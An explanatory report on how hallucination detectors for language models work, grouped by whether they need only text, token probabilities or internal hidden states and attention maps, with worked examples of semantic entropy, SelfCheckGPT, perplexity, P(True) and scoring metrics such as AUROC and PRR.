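# Hallucination detectors and the model access they need: text, token probabilities, hidden states and attention maps

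## What a hallucination detector can read from a language model

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its sentences are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or when the source the model was given does not support it. A hallucination detector estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Some detectors look the answer up in a search engine or a database. Many others compute an uncertainty score using only what the model produces as it writes. The score is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

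The information a detector can use depends on its user's access to the language model. A customer of a commercial model sees the text and sometimes a probability for each token. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can also read the hidden states and attention weights it computed while generating the text.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination. Factuality hallucinations contradict real-world facts or invent new ones, as when a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the prompt, a supplied document or the answer's own logic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the FDA, the American drug regulator,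 rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article said the FDA approved it in 2019. An answer can also be faithful but false, for example when a summary repeats a newspaper's mistake.

The older sense of "hallucination" is unfaithfulness, meaning text that isn't grounded in the input. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term widened to cover false statements in general as models became more capable. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for narrowing it again to exclude answers that admit doubt, because those answers warn the reader. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most papers still treat all wrong answers alike.

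### From question to answer inside a transformer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has so far written "The capital of Australia is". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which all produce the next word through the same steps. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe these steps to ask what a detector could read at each one.

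The model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The vector for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer, and each layer computes it by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The feed-forward update depends on one token's vector alone. Attention carries information between tokens, and it does so in parallel units called heads. Each head derives three shorter vectors from every token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight with which token *i* draws on token *j* is

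aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query of token *i*, kⱼ is the key of token *j*, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over every token *m* up to and including *i*. This operation, exponentiating a set of scores and dividing each by the total, is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

Take the three tokens "capital", "of" and "Australia", with invented numbers and d = 4. If the query of "Australia" has products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys, dividing by √4 leaves 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Those weights form the bottom row of the head's attention map:

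| Token | draws on "capital" | draws on "of" | draws on "Australia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 1.00 | – | – |
| "of" | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| "Australia" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The upper right of the attention map is empty because no token can use information from a later one. The head uses the weights in the map to average the value vectors, and the result goes into the attention update. A real map has a row and a column for every token in the text, and the model computes one map for each head in each layer.

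After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by a large matrix to get the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into token probabilities. If the whole vocabulary were "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is wrong. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt would produce "Canberra" about one time in four. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, though software usually adds up their logarithms (logprobs) instead.

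### Uncertainty as a sign of error

A model that assigns a probability of 0.67 to one city and 0.24 to another has little basis for either, yet it still answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, much as exams do for students. If models guess when they are uncertain, signs of uncertainty should help identify the guesses. A detector computes a score from those signs and flags every answer whose score exceeds a threshold.

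Uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. A model can spread probability over wordings that mean the same thing, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" in an example from Liang and colleagues, and a high uncertainty score then flags a good answer. A more serious failure occurs when the model is confident but wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, placed them in a new framing (such as a child asking for help with a school project), and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These percentages may not apply to everyday use, because the framings were designed to provoke mistakes and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. But the confident errors recurred from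 one framing to the other far more often than expected by chance, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise.

In those cases the model had the right answer available. A model can also be certain and wrong because it never learned the fact, and *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of error. Asking the model again does not necessarily help with either kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across random samples are at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones.

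Kim and colleagues isolated wrong answers that persisted across every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they tried, without the model ever expressing doubt. When one of the instructions invited the model to reply "I don't know", this group shrank from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of the errors left in this group, though results varied widely between detectors. As models get better at declining questions they are unsure of, confident errors make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

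Some of these errors may still show in the model's internal states. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A detector with access only to the answers would have no evidence of the error in such a case.

### Three levels of access

Detectors fall into three groups by what they need to see. Each level of access includes everything in the rows above it.

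| Level | What it adds | In the Australia example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text of answers, including repeated ones | "Sydney", and perhaps "Canberra" on a second try |
| Gray-box | Token probabilities or logits | 0.67 for "Sydney", 0.24 for "Canberra" |
| White-box | Hidden states, attention maps and other internal signals | The vector behind the word "is" at every layer; the map of every head |

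*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 16 detectors, and *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) both define the access levels this way. Kang and colleagues use the same three names but include some embeddings in the gray-box level. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box.

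Because of this disagreement, one method can have three labels. P(True) asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the reply "True". Kang and colleagues call it black-box, although they describe it as using token probabilities. Ou and colleagues call it white-box. Li and colleagues classify a self-evaluation method of the same design as gray-box. A reader who compares "white-box" results across papers may therefore be comparing detectors that need very different access to the model.

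This report follows *OpenHalDet* in calling a method gray-box if it needs even one token probability, and white-box if it needs hidden states or attention weights. The distinction matters in practice because a company can return token probabilities with its text without exposing hidden states or attention weights, although the strongest closed models now mostly return text alone.

### What the text does not give away

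The text and the model's weights (its learned parameters) determine every hidden state and attention map. Chance enters only when the decoding rule picks a token. Anyone with the weights can therefore recover all the internal signals, apart from small rounding differences between machines, by running a saved transcript through the model in a single forward pass. Someone with only the transcript cannot do this, and running the text through a different model would produce that model's hidden states instead.

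Asking the closed model the same question many times estimates its output distribution but does not reveal its hidden states or attention maps. A thousand samples would contain about 665 "Sydney", 245 "Canberra" and 90 "Melbourne", enough to estimate the token probabilities to within a percentage point or two. More samples would only make this estimate more precise.

Nobody can work backwards from the token probabilities to the computation that produced them, because each step discards information. Liang and colleagues describe what is lost at each step. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Hidden states that differ only in length give the same prediction, because the model normalises them before computing logits. Many combinations of updates from attention heads and feed-forward networks add up to the same hidden state.

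*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for long enough texts, even the exact output of an attention head does not in general determine its attention weights. The output for one token is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token in the text. These vectors span no more dimensions than the head has, which is 64 in BERT, the model studied in the paper. Once a text exceeds that number by at least two tokens, weight can be shifted between tokens in ways that leave the sum unchanged. The shifted weights can stay positive and still add up to one, so in general infinitely many attention maps fit the same head output, and therefore the same model output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) restates the result and stresses that it applies to realistic inputs.

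This shows that any detector that depends on the discarded information needs the model's weights, but not that the information helps to catch errors.

### How to score a detector

To test a detector, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and check whether the detector gave the wrong ones higher scores. The marking can be wrong too. Li and colleagues, for example, had the model GPT-4o-mini grade the answers against references, and they left abstentions out of the comparison.

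Suppose a detector gives five answers these uncertainty scores:

| Answer | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.5 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores above a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong answers (A and C) and three right ones (B, D and E) make six pairs. A scores above all three right answers, and C scores above D and E but below B, so the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

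PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, measures what a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers first. The table follows the accuracy of the answers that remain:

| Answers discarded | This detector | Ideal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The formula, as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) states it, compares the areas under these curves:

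PRR = (detector − random) / (ideal − random)

If the average height of each column is taken as its area, PRR is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. PRR measures the gain against both the ideal and the random order, so it remains reliable when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers it for this reason.

A single confident error sharply lowers both measures. If E were the second wrong answer instead of C, AUROC would drop to 0.5 and PRR to about −0.36, because the user would throw away good answers and keep the bad one to the end. PRR can be negative, although published descriptions often give its range as 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues report −0.024 for one detector on school maths problems. Both measures also depend only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank answers well and still leave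 its user without a sensible threshold for raising an alarm.

Detectors also differ in what they need before they can score an answer. A label-free detector, such as the average logprob of an answer, needs no answers marked right or wrong. A supervised detector learns from marked answers, usually by training a small classifier on signals from the model. Kang and colleagues report that supervised detectors have strong accuracy but may transfer poorly to new subjects and new models, and that their labels are costly to collect. Some detectors can be trained without these labels. HaloScope, which they survey, sorts unmarked answers into two groups by the geometry of their hidden states and then trains a classifier on those groups. Some supervised detectors also work without access to the model's internals. LARS, also in the survey, learns from marked answers but uses only the text and its token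 probabilities.

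## Detectors that need only the model's text

A customer who receives only text can look for uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, or by asking the model how confident it is. A method published in 2026 instead uses a second model to look for patterns in a single answer.

Comparing answers works because a guess tends to change from one attempt to the next, as from "Sydney" to "Canberra" in the Australia example. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before the softmax. Near zero, the model repeats its most likely answer, so there is nothing to compare. Higher temperatures give more varied but less accurate answers.

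### Checking each sentence against other samples

A long answer can mix true sentences with false ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore score each sentence separately:

1. The model writes the answer that the user wants to check, at temperature 0.
2. The model responds to the same prompt 20 more times, at temperature 1.
3. An entailment model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples. This is a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
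4. The sentence's score is its average probability of contradiction across the samples.

For one sentence and one sample, that probability is

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

where z_c and z_e are the entailment model's logits for "contradiction" and "entailment". Suppose a biography says that its subject studied in Leeds. If two samples name York and get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third names Leeds and gets 0.1, the sentence scores 0.6. The formula leaves out the "neutral" logit, so a sample that never mentions the subject's education still affects the score.

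Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The entailment version detected these sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. Asking a large language model whether each sample supports each sentence worked slightly better, but it takes about 160 extra calls for a typical passage of eight sentences with 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues therefore suggest the entailment version as the practical choice. A much cruder version, which scores a sentence by its rarest word across all the samples, also did well.

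### Treating the answers as a graph

For short answers, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, compare every sample with every other. They treat the samples as points in a graph and the similarity of two samples as the strength of the link between them. If aᵢⱼ is the probability that answer *i* entails answer *j*, the link is the average of the two directions:

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / 2

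These links form a matrix W with a row and a column for each of the *m* answers. The degree dᵢ of answer *i* is the sum of its row. Dividing dᵢ by *m* gives a confidence score for that answer, and one minus the average of these scores gives an uncertainty score for the whole question.

Lin and colleagues use the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" with three sampled answers. If the first two count as identical and the third as completely different, the measures come out as follows:

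| Answer | Degree | Confidence | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Olympia" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| "Corinth" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The average confidence is 0.56, so the uncertainty of the question is 0.44.

The last column shows a second measure, eccentricity. Both it and the third measure use the graph's normalised Laplacian,

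L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each answer a position, with similar answers close together. Eccentricity is an answer's distance from the average position, and "Corinth" lies twice as far out as the other two.

The third measure is a sum over the eigenvalues λₖ of L:

U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

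In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, so U is 2, the number of different meanings. With graded similarities, U can be fractional. If the two Olympia answers had a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to "Corinth", U would be 1.71.

Degree and eccentricity can score individual answers, while the eigenvalue sum scores only the question. Lin and colleagues found that scores for individual answers better predicted which answers were right. The choice among the three measures mattered less than the method of computing similarity. The measures performed worse when two answers counted as similar merely because neither contradicted the other. For example, a model gave ten answers when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Most were poor, but few contradicted each other, so the estimated uncertainty was low.

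### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Entropy over exact wordings makes a model look more uncertain than it is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two that mean the same thing lowers it to 0.33 nats.

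Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers. The method samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and groups them with an entailment model, putting two answers together only if each entails the other. The entailment model's input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. The method compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none match. It then computes the entropy over the groups.

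Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1:

| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Canberra | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

### Counting answers or weighting them

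The calculation above uses only counts, so it needs no token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this version discrete semantic entropy. Their standard version is gray-box, because it weights each group by the probability the model gave to the answers in it:

P(group) = (summed probability of the group's answers) / (summed probability of all sampled answers)

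For longer answers, they replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that length alone does not make an answer look unlikely. In the Australia example, the three distinct answers have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give an exact entropy of 0.83. The count version gave 0.90 because ten samples only approximate those probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two versions on six open-weight models and five sets of questions, and found that both versions detected errors about equally well. This suggests that a customer who sees only text loses little accuracy by using the count version. The researchers used only the count version for GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time.

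Counting does have a bias. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared it with the weighted version computed from 100 samples and found that ten-sample counts give too low an entropy on average, because rare meanings often never appear. They borrow a correction from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once. If *n* answers form *k* groups, and *f* of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

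kn / (n − f)

For groups of 6, 3 and 1, that is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. Adjusting the entropy for the missing fraction raises it from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a newer correction for the same problem.

The number of distinct meanings among a model's sampled answers can by itself help detect errors, and a more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect them better. On trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues counted an average of 3.9 distinct meanings in ten samples when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. McCabe and colleagues tested estimators of this number, and two of them flagged wrong answers better than all but one of the other black-box methods they compared.

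Longer texts need an extra step, since two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim.

### Asking the model how confident it is

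The text-only detector that takes the least compute is a prompt such as "State your confidence as a percentage", since it needs no repeated sampling or second model. Researchers call the reply verbalized confidence. P(True), a self-check that normally uses a token probability, also has a text-only form. Lin and colleagues note that a user could ask for the verdict many times and count how often the model replies "True", though this requires repeated sampling.

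Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. But broader tests then found that models were systematically overconfident and that the wording of the request had a large effect.

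Small models are particularly bad at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. Some replies contained no confidence figure that software could extract.

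AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence alone would not lower it. It falls because the model gives nearly every answer the same score. If 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones share the top score, AUROC cannot exceed 0.505, however well the model scores the rest.

The problem persists in larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 95% confidence receives a penalty of 0.90, while one with 60% confidence receives 0.36. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

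A model's hidden states may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states that tracks accuracy well, and a separate, almost perpendicular direction that tracks stated confidence. A customer who sees only the reply has only the stated confidence, which is the less reliable signal. Stated confidence was also generally a weaker detector than agreement between samples in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

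### Following an answer from token to token

Wilson and Akrout avoid both repeated sampling and self-report by treating a model's output as a dynamical system, one whose next state follows from its current state by a fixed rule. Their detector reads the text of one answer, but the user also has to run an auxiliary embedding model that produces a vector for every token. They tried five embedding models, ranging from 30 million to 8 billion parameters.

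The method assumes that these vectors follow different paths through true and false answers. Wilson and Akrout collect answers already marked right or wrong, reduce each vector to 500 numbers and add products of the most important ones. They then fit two matrices by least squares. One predicts the next token's vector from the current one in right answers, and the other does the same in wrong answers. To check a new answer, they run both predictions along it and compare the total errors:

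score = error of the "wrong" matrix − error of the "right" matrix

A low score means that the answer moves more like the wrong examples, and the detector flags it.

This means the method needs only the text from the model that wrote the answer, although it uses the hidden states of the embedding model. It is also supervised, unlike the sampling methods above. With the largest embedding model, it correctly classified 99% of summaries in one dataset but only 66% to 68% of answers in two others, where guessing would give 50%. Each test used the same dataset for fitting and testing, so it is unclear how well the matrices would work on new subjects.

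Wilson and Akrout's reported advantage over SelfCheckGPT also depends on comparing against one of its weaker versions. On the GPT-3 biographies, they list a score of up to 85.3 for their own method and 81.96 for SelfCheckGPT, the figure Manakul and colleagues published for that version. SelfCheckGPT's entailment version scored 92.50.

### Cost, faulty grouping and consistent errors

Methods that compare samples multiply the compute needed for each answer. Ten samples require ten more generations, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the entailment model. Those runs need little compute because the entailment model is far smaller than the model that writes the answers. Where the provider allows sampling, fewer than ten samples may be enough. Lin and colleagues saw large gains from three, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes to stop sampling once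 the entropy estimate is precise enough.

The entailment model also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Numbers and dates cause particular trouble. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment models often fail to match a numeral with the same number in words, yet treat nearby dates as equivalent. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The grouping step put the two versions in separate groups, and the detector flagged a correct answer.

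Using a large language model as the judge does not remove the problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% on short factual answers, with most of the errors on wordy refusals. A single mistake can change a score a lot. Splitting the group of six "Sydney" answers into four and two would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28 nats, and merging "Canberra" with "Sydney" instead would lower it to 0.33.

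Better grouping cannot help when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Ten identical wrong answers belong in one group, so their entropy is zero. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) treats this as the correct result for a measure of the model's confidence. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to "confabulations", errors that change with the random seed.

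*Too Consistent to Detect* measured the effect by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Some scores fell below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary slightly between samples, while the repeated errors did not. This failure is largely a result of the test's design, which selected the repeated errors for their consistency.

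A test is fairer when its questions are chosen without regard to consistency. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58.

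## Detectors that need token probabilities

The sampling methods above estimate a model's probabilities by running it many times. Some interfaces return a probability with every token, so a detector can score an answer from a single run.

### Sequence probability, perplexity and token entropy

The simplest score uses the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer of L tokens, y₁ to y_L, that is

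P(answer) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

One minus this sequence probability serves as the uncertainty score. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logprobs:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

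Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with either the single word "Sydney" or a full sentence ending in "Sydney". The model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.67 in both cases, and assigns 0.95 to each of the five words before it in the sentence.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Average logprob | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.67 | −0.40 | 1.49 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | 0.52 | −0.11 | 1.12 |

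The two answers make the same claim, and the model's uncertainty about the city is the same in both. The sentence looks less certain than the other answer by sequence probability but more certain by perplexity, because perplexity averages in five easily predicted words.

Which measure works better depends on the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures on four open-weight models. They had similar PRR on question answering, and perplexity did slightly better on translation. On summaries, perplexity had a negative PRR for all four models, so discarding the summaries with the highest perplexity was worse than discarding summaries at random.

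Token entropy applies the entropy formula given earlier, −Σ p ln p, to the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at one position. It measures the model's uncertainty at that position, regardless of which token the decoding rule then picks. A detector can score a whole claim by taking the average or maximum entropy over the claim's tokens. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that the maximum worked noticeably better, perhaps because one wrong name is enough to make a claim false.

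Pointwise mutual information, a related score that Kang and colleagues include in their survey, is meant to measure faithfulness to a source document. It compares each token's probability with and without the document. If a token is just as likely without the document, the document gives it little support. The user has to score the finished answer again without the document, which is impossible if the interface reports probabilities only for newly generated text.

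### Discounting uncertainty about wording

Suppose a model writing a biography has produced "She studied" and must choose the next word. It may be undecided between two facts ("painting" or "acting"), between two wordings ("painting" or "art"), or between two kinds of information, since "in" would begin a statement about where she studied. Only the first kind of indecision suggests that the claim may be false. Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability to measure that kind alone:

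1. Take the ten likeliest candidates for the word, including the one the model wrote.
2. Substitute each candidate into the text, and have an entailment model compare the result with the original.
3. Treat candidates that entail the original as the same fact and those that contradict it as rival facts. Drop the neutral ones, which begin a different kind of claim.
4. Divide the probability of the same fact by the combined probability of the same fact and its rivals.

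With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "painting" (written) | 0.35 | same fact |
| "art" | 0.25 | same fact |
| "acting" | 0.20 | rival fact |
| "in" | 0.15 | dropped |

The score for "painting" is (0.35 + 0.25) / (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20) = 0.75, while its raw probability was 0.35. Function words such as "the" always score 1. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its words' scores.

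Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on claims from biographies of famous people, which an automatic fact-checker compared with Wikipedia. On three open-weight models, it had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, against 0.59 to 0.64 for sequence probability. The fact-checker agreed with human annotators only 77% of the time. On 100 claims that people checked, the AUROC was 0.78 for claim-conditioned probability and 0.67 for sequence probability. In a biography of the singer Madonna, claim-conditioned probability flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, while sequence probability flagged a correct claim instead.

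The advantage may not extend far beyond biographies. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared detectors on question answering, summarization and translation, and found that claim-conditioned probability had a lower average PRR (0.26) than plain sequence probability (0.31).

### Weighting tokens and samples by relevance

In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) present SAR, a method that changes how much each token's probability counts without changing the probability itself. It is based on the observation that a few words carry most of an answer's meaning. In their example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume answers "density of an object". The word "density" answers the question, but "of" contributes most of the uncertainty.

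To find a token's relevance, SAR deletes the token and uses a small similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights that add up to one. The score is the weighted sum of the negative logprobs. With invented numbers:

| Token | Probability | −ln p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "density" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| "of" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
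| "an" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| "object" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Equal weights would give a score of 0.51, with nearly four-fifths of it coming from "of". The relevance weights lower the score to 0.27.

SAR also compares several sampled answers. It raises the probability of each answer according to how closely the others resemble it:

adjusted P(sⱼ) = P(sⱼ) + (1/t) Σₖ similarity(sⱼ, sₖ) × P(sₖ)

The sum runs over all the other samples, and the constant *t* controls how much they count. The uncertainty score is the average of −ln(adjusted P). If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, and the similarity model scores them as identical, both rise to 0.9 when *t* is 1. Semantic entropy also merges such answers, but it makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair. Duan and colleagues checked those decisions by hand on longer answers and judged about 37% of them unsatisfactory.

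Most of SAR's gain came from comparing samples. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, with five samples per question, the average AUROC was 0.675 for unweighted logprobs and 0.678 with token weights. Comparing samples raised it to 0.727, and combining both steps gave 0.724. This suggests that the token weights help little when a user can generate only one answer. Li and colleagues use only the sample comparison in their benchmark, to save time.

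### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True), which Anthropic introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), also avoids problems of wording, because it uses the probability of a single token. After answering a question, the model receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is true. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability that the reply begins with "True".

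When a model is asked whether its own answer is true, the reply "True" looks the same in text whether its probability was 0.60 or 0.99. A detector with access to the probability can distinguish these cases without repeated sampling, although the model has to run a second time to judge the answer. Anthropic found that larger models judged their own answers better, and that showing a model several of its own samples before asking it to judge an answer helped further.

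Later results were weaker. On the biography claims, Fadeeva and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61 for P(True). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented the same answers to six open-weight models either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message gives better calibrated scores without retraining, but it would not necessarily improve AUROC.

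### How many probabilities each method needs

Interfaces that return token probabilities usually list only a few alternatives at each position. The methods differ in how much this matters:

| Probabilities needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| The chosen token's | Sequence probability, perplexity, SAR |
| The top few | Claim-conditioned probability; P(True), in case the reply is not "True" |
| The full vocabulary | Exact token entropy |

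Claim-conditioned probability has an AUROC about 0.02 lower with five candidates than with ten, and using more than eight doesn't improve it. When a word spans several tokens, the model must also continue each candidate until the word is complete.

A short list still gives limits for token entropy. Suppose an interface returns only "Sydney" at 0.67 and "Canberra" at 0.24, leaving 0.09 unaccounted for. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) treats the remainder as one extra token, which gives a lower limit of 0.83 nats. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) finds an upper limit by spreading the remainder evenly over all the other tokens that the decoding rule could pick. If Q is the remainder and M is the number of those tokens, this adds

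Q ln(M / Q)

to the entropy of the listed tokens. The upper limit is 1.18 nats if the decoding rule considers only the 50 likeliest tokens, and 1.86 if it considers a vocabulary of 100,000.

The probability left outside the top few tokens is usually small. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) found that, on average, the five most likely tokens held 88% to 98% of the probability in the 12 models it tested, and the top 20 held 95% to 99.7%. But the remainder is probably larger when the model is uncertain, which is when a detector most needs an accurate figure.

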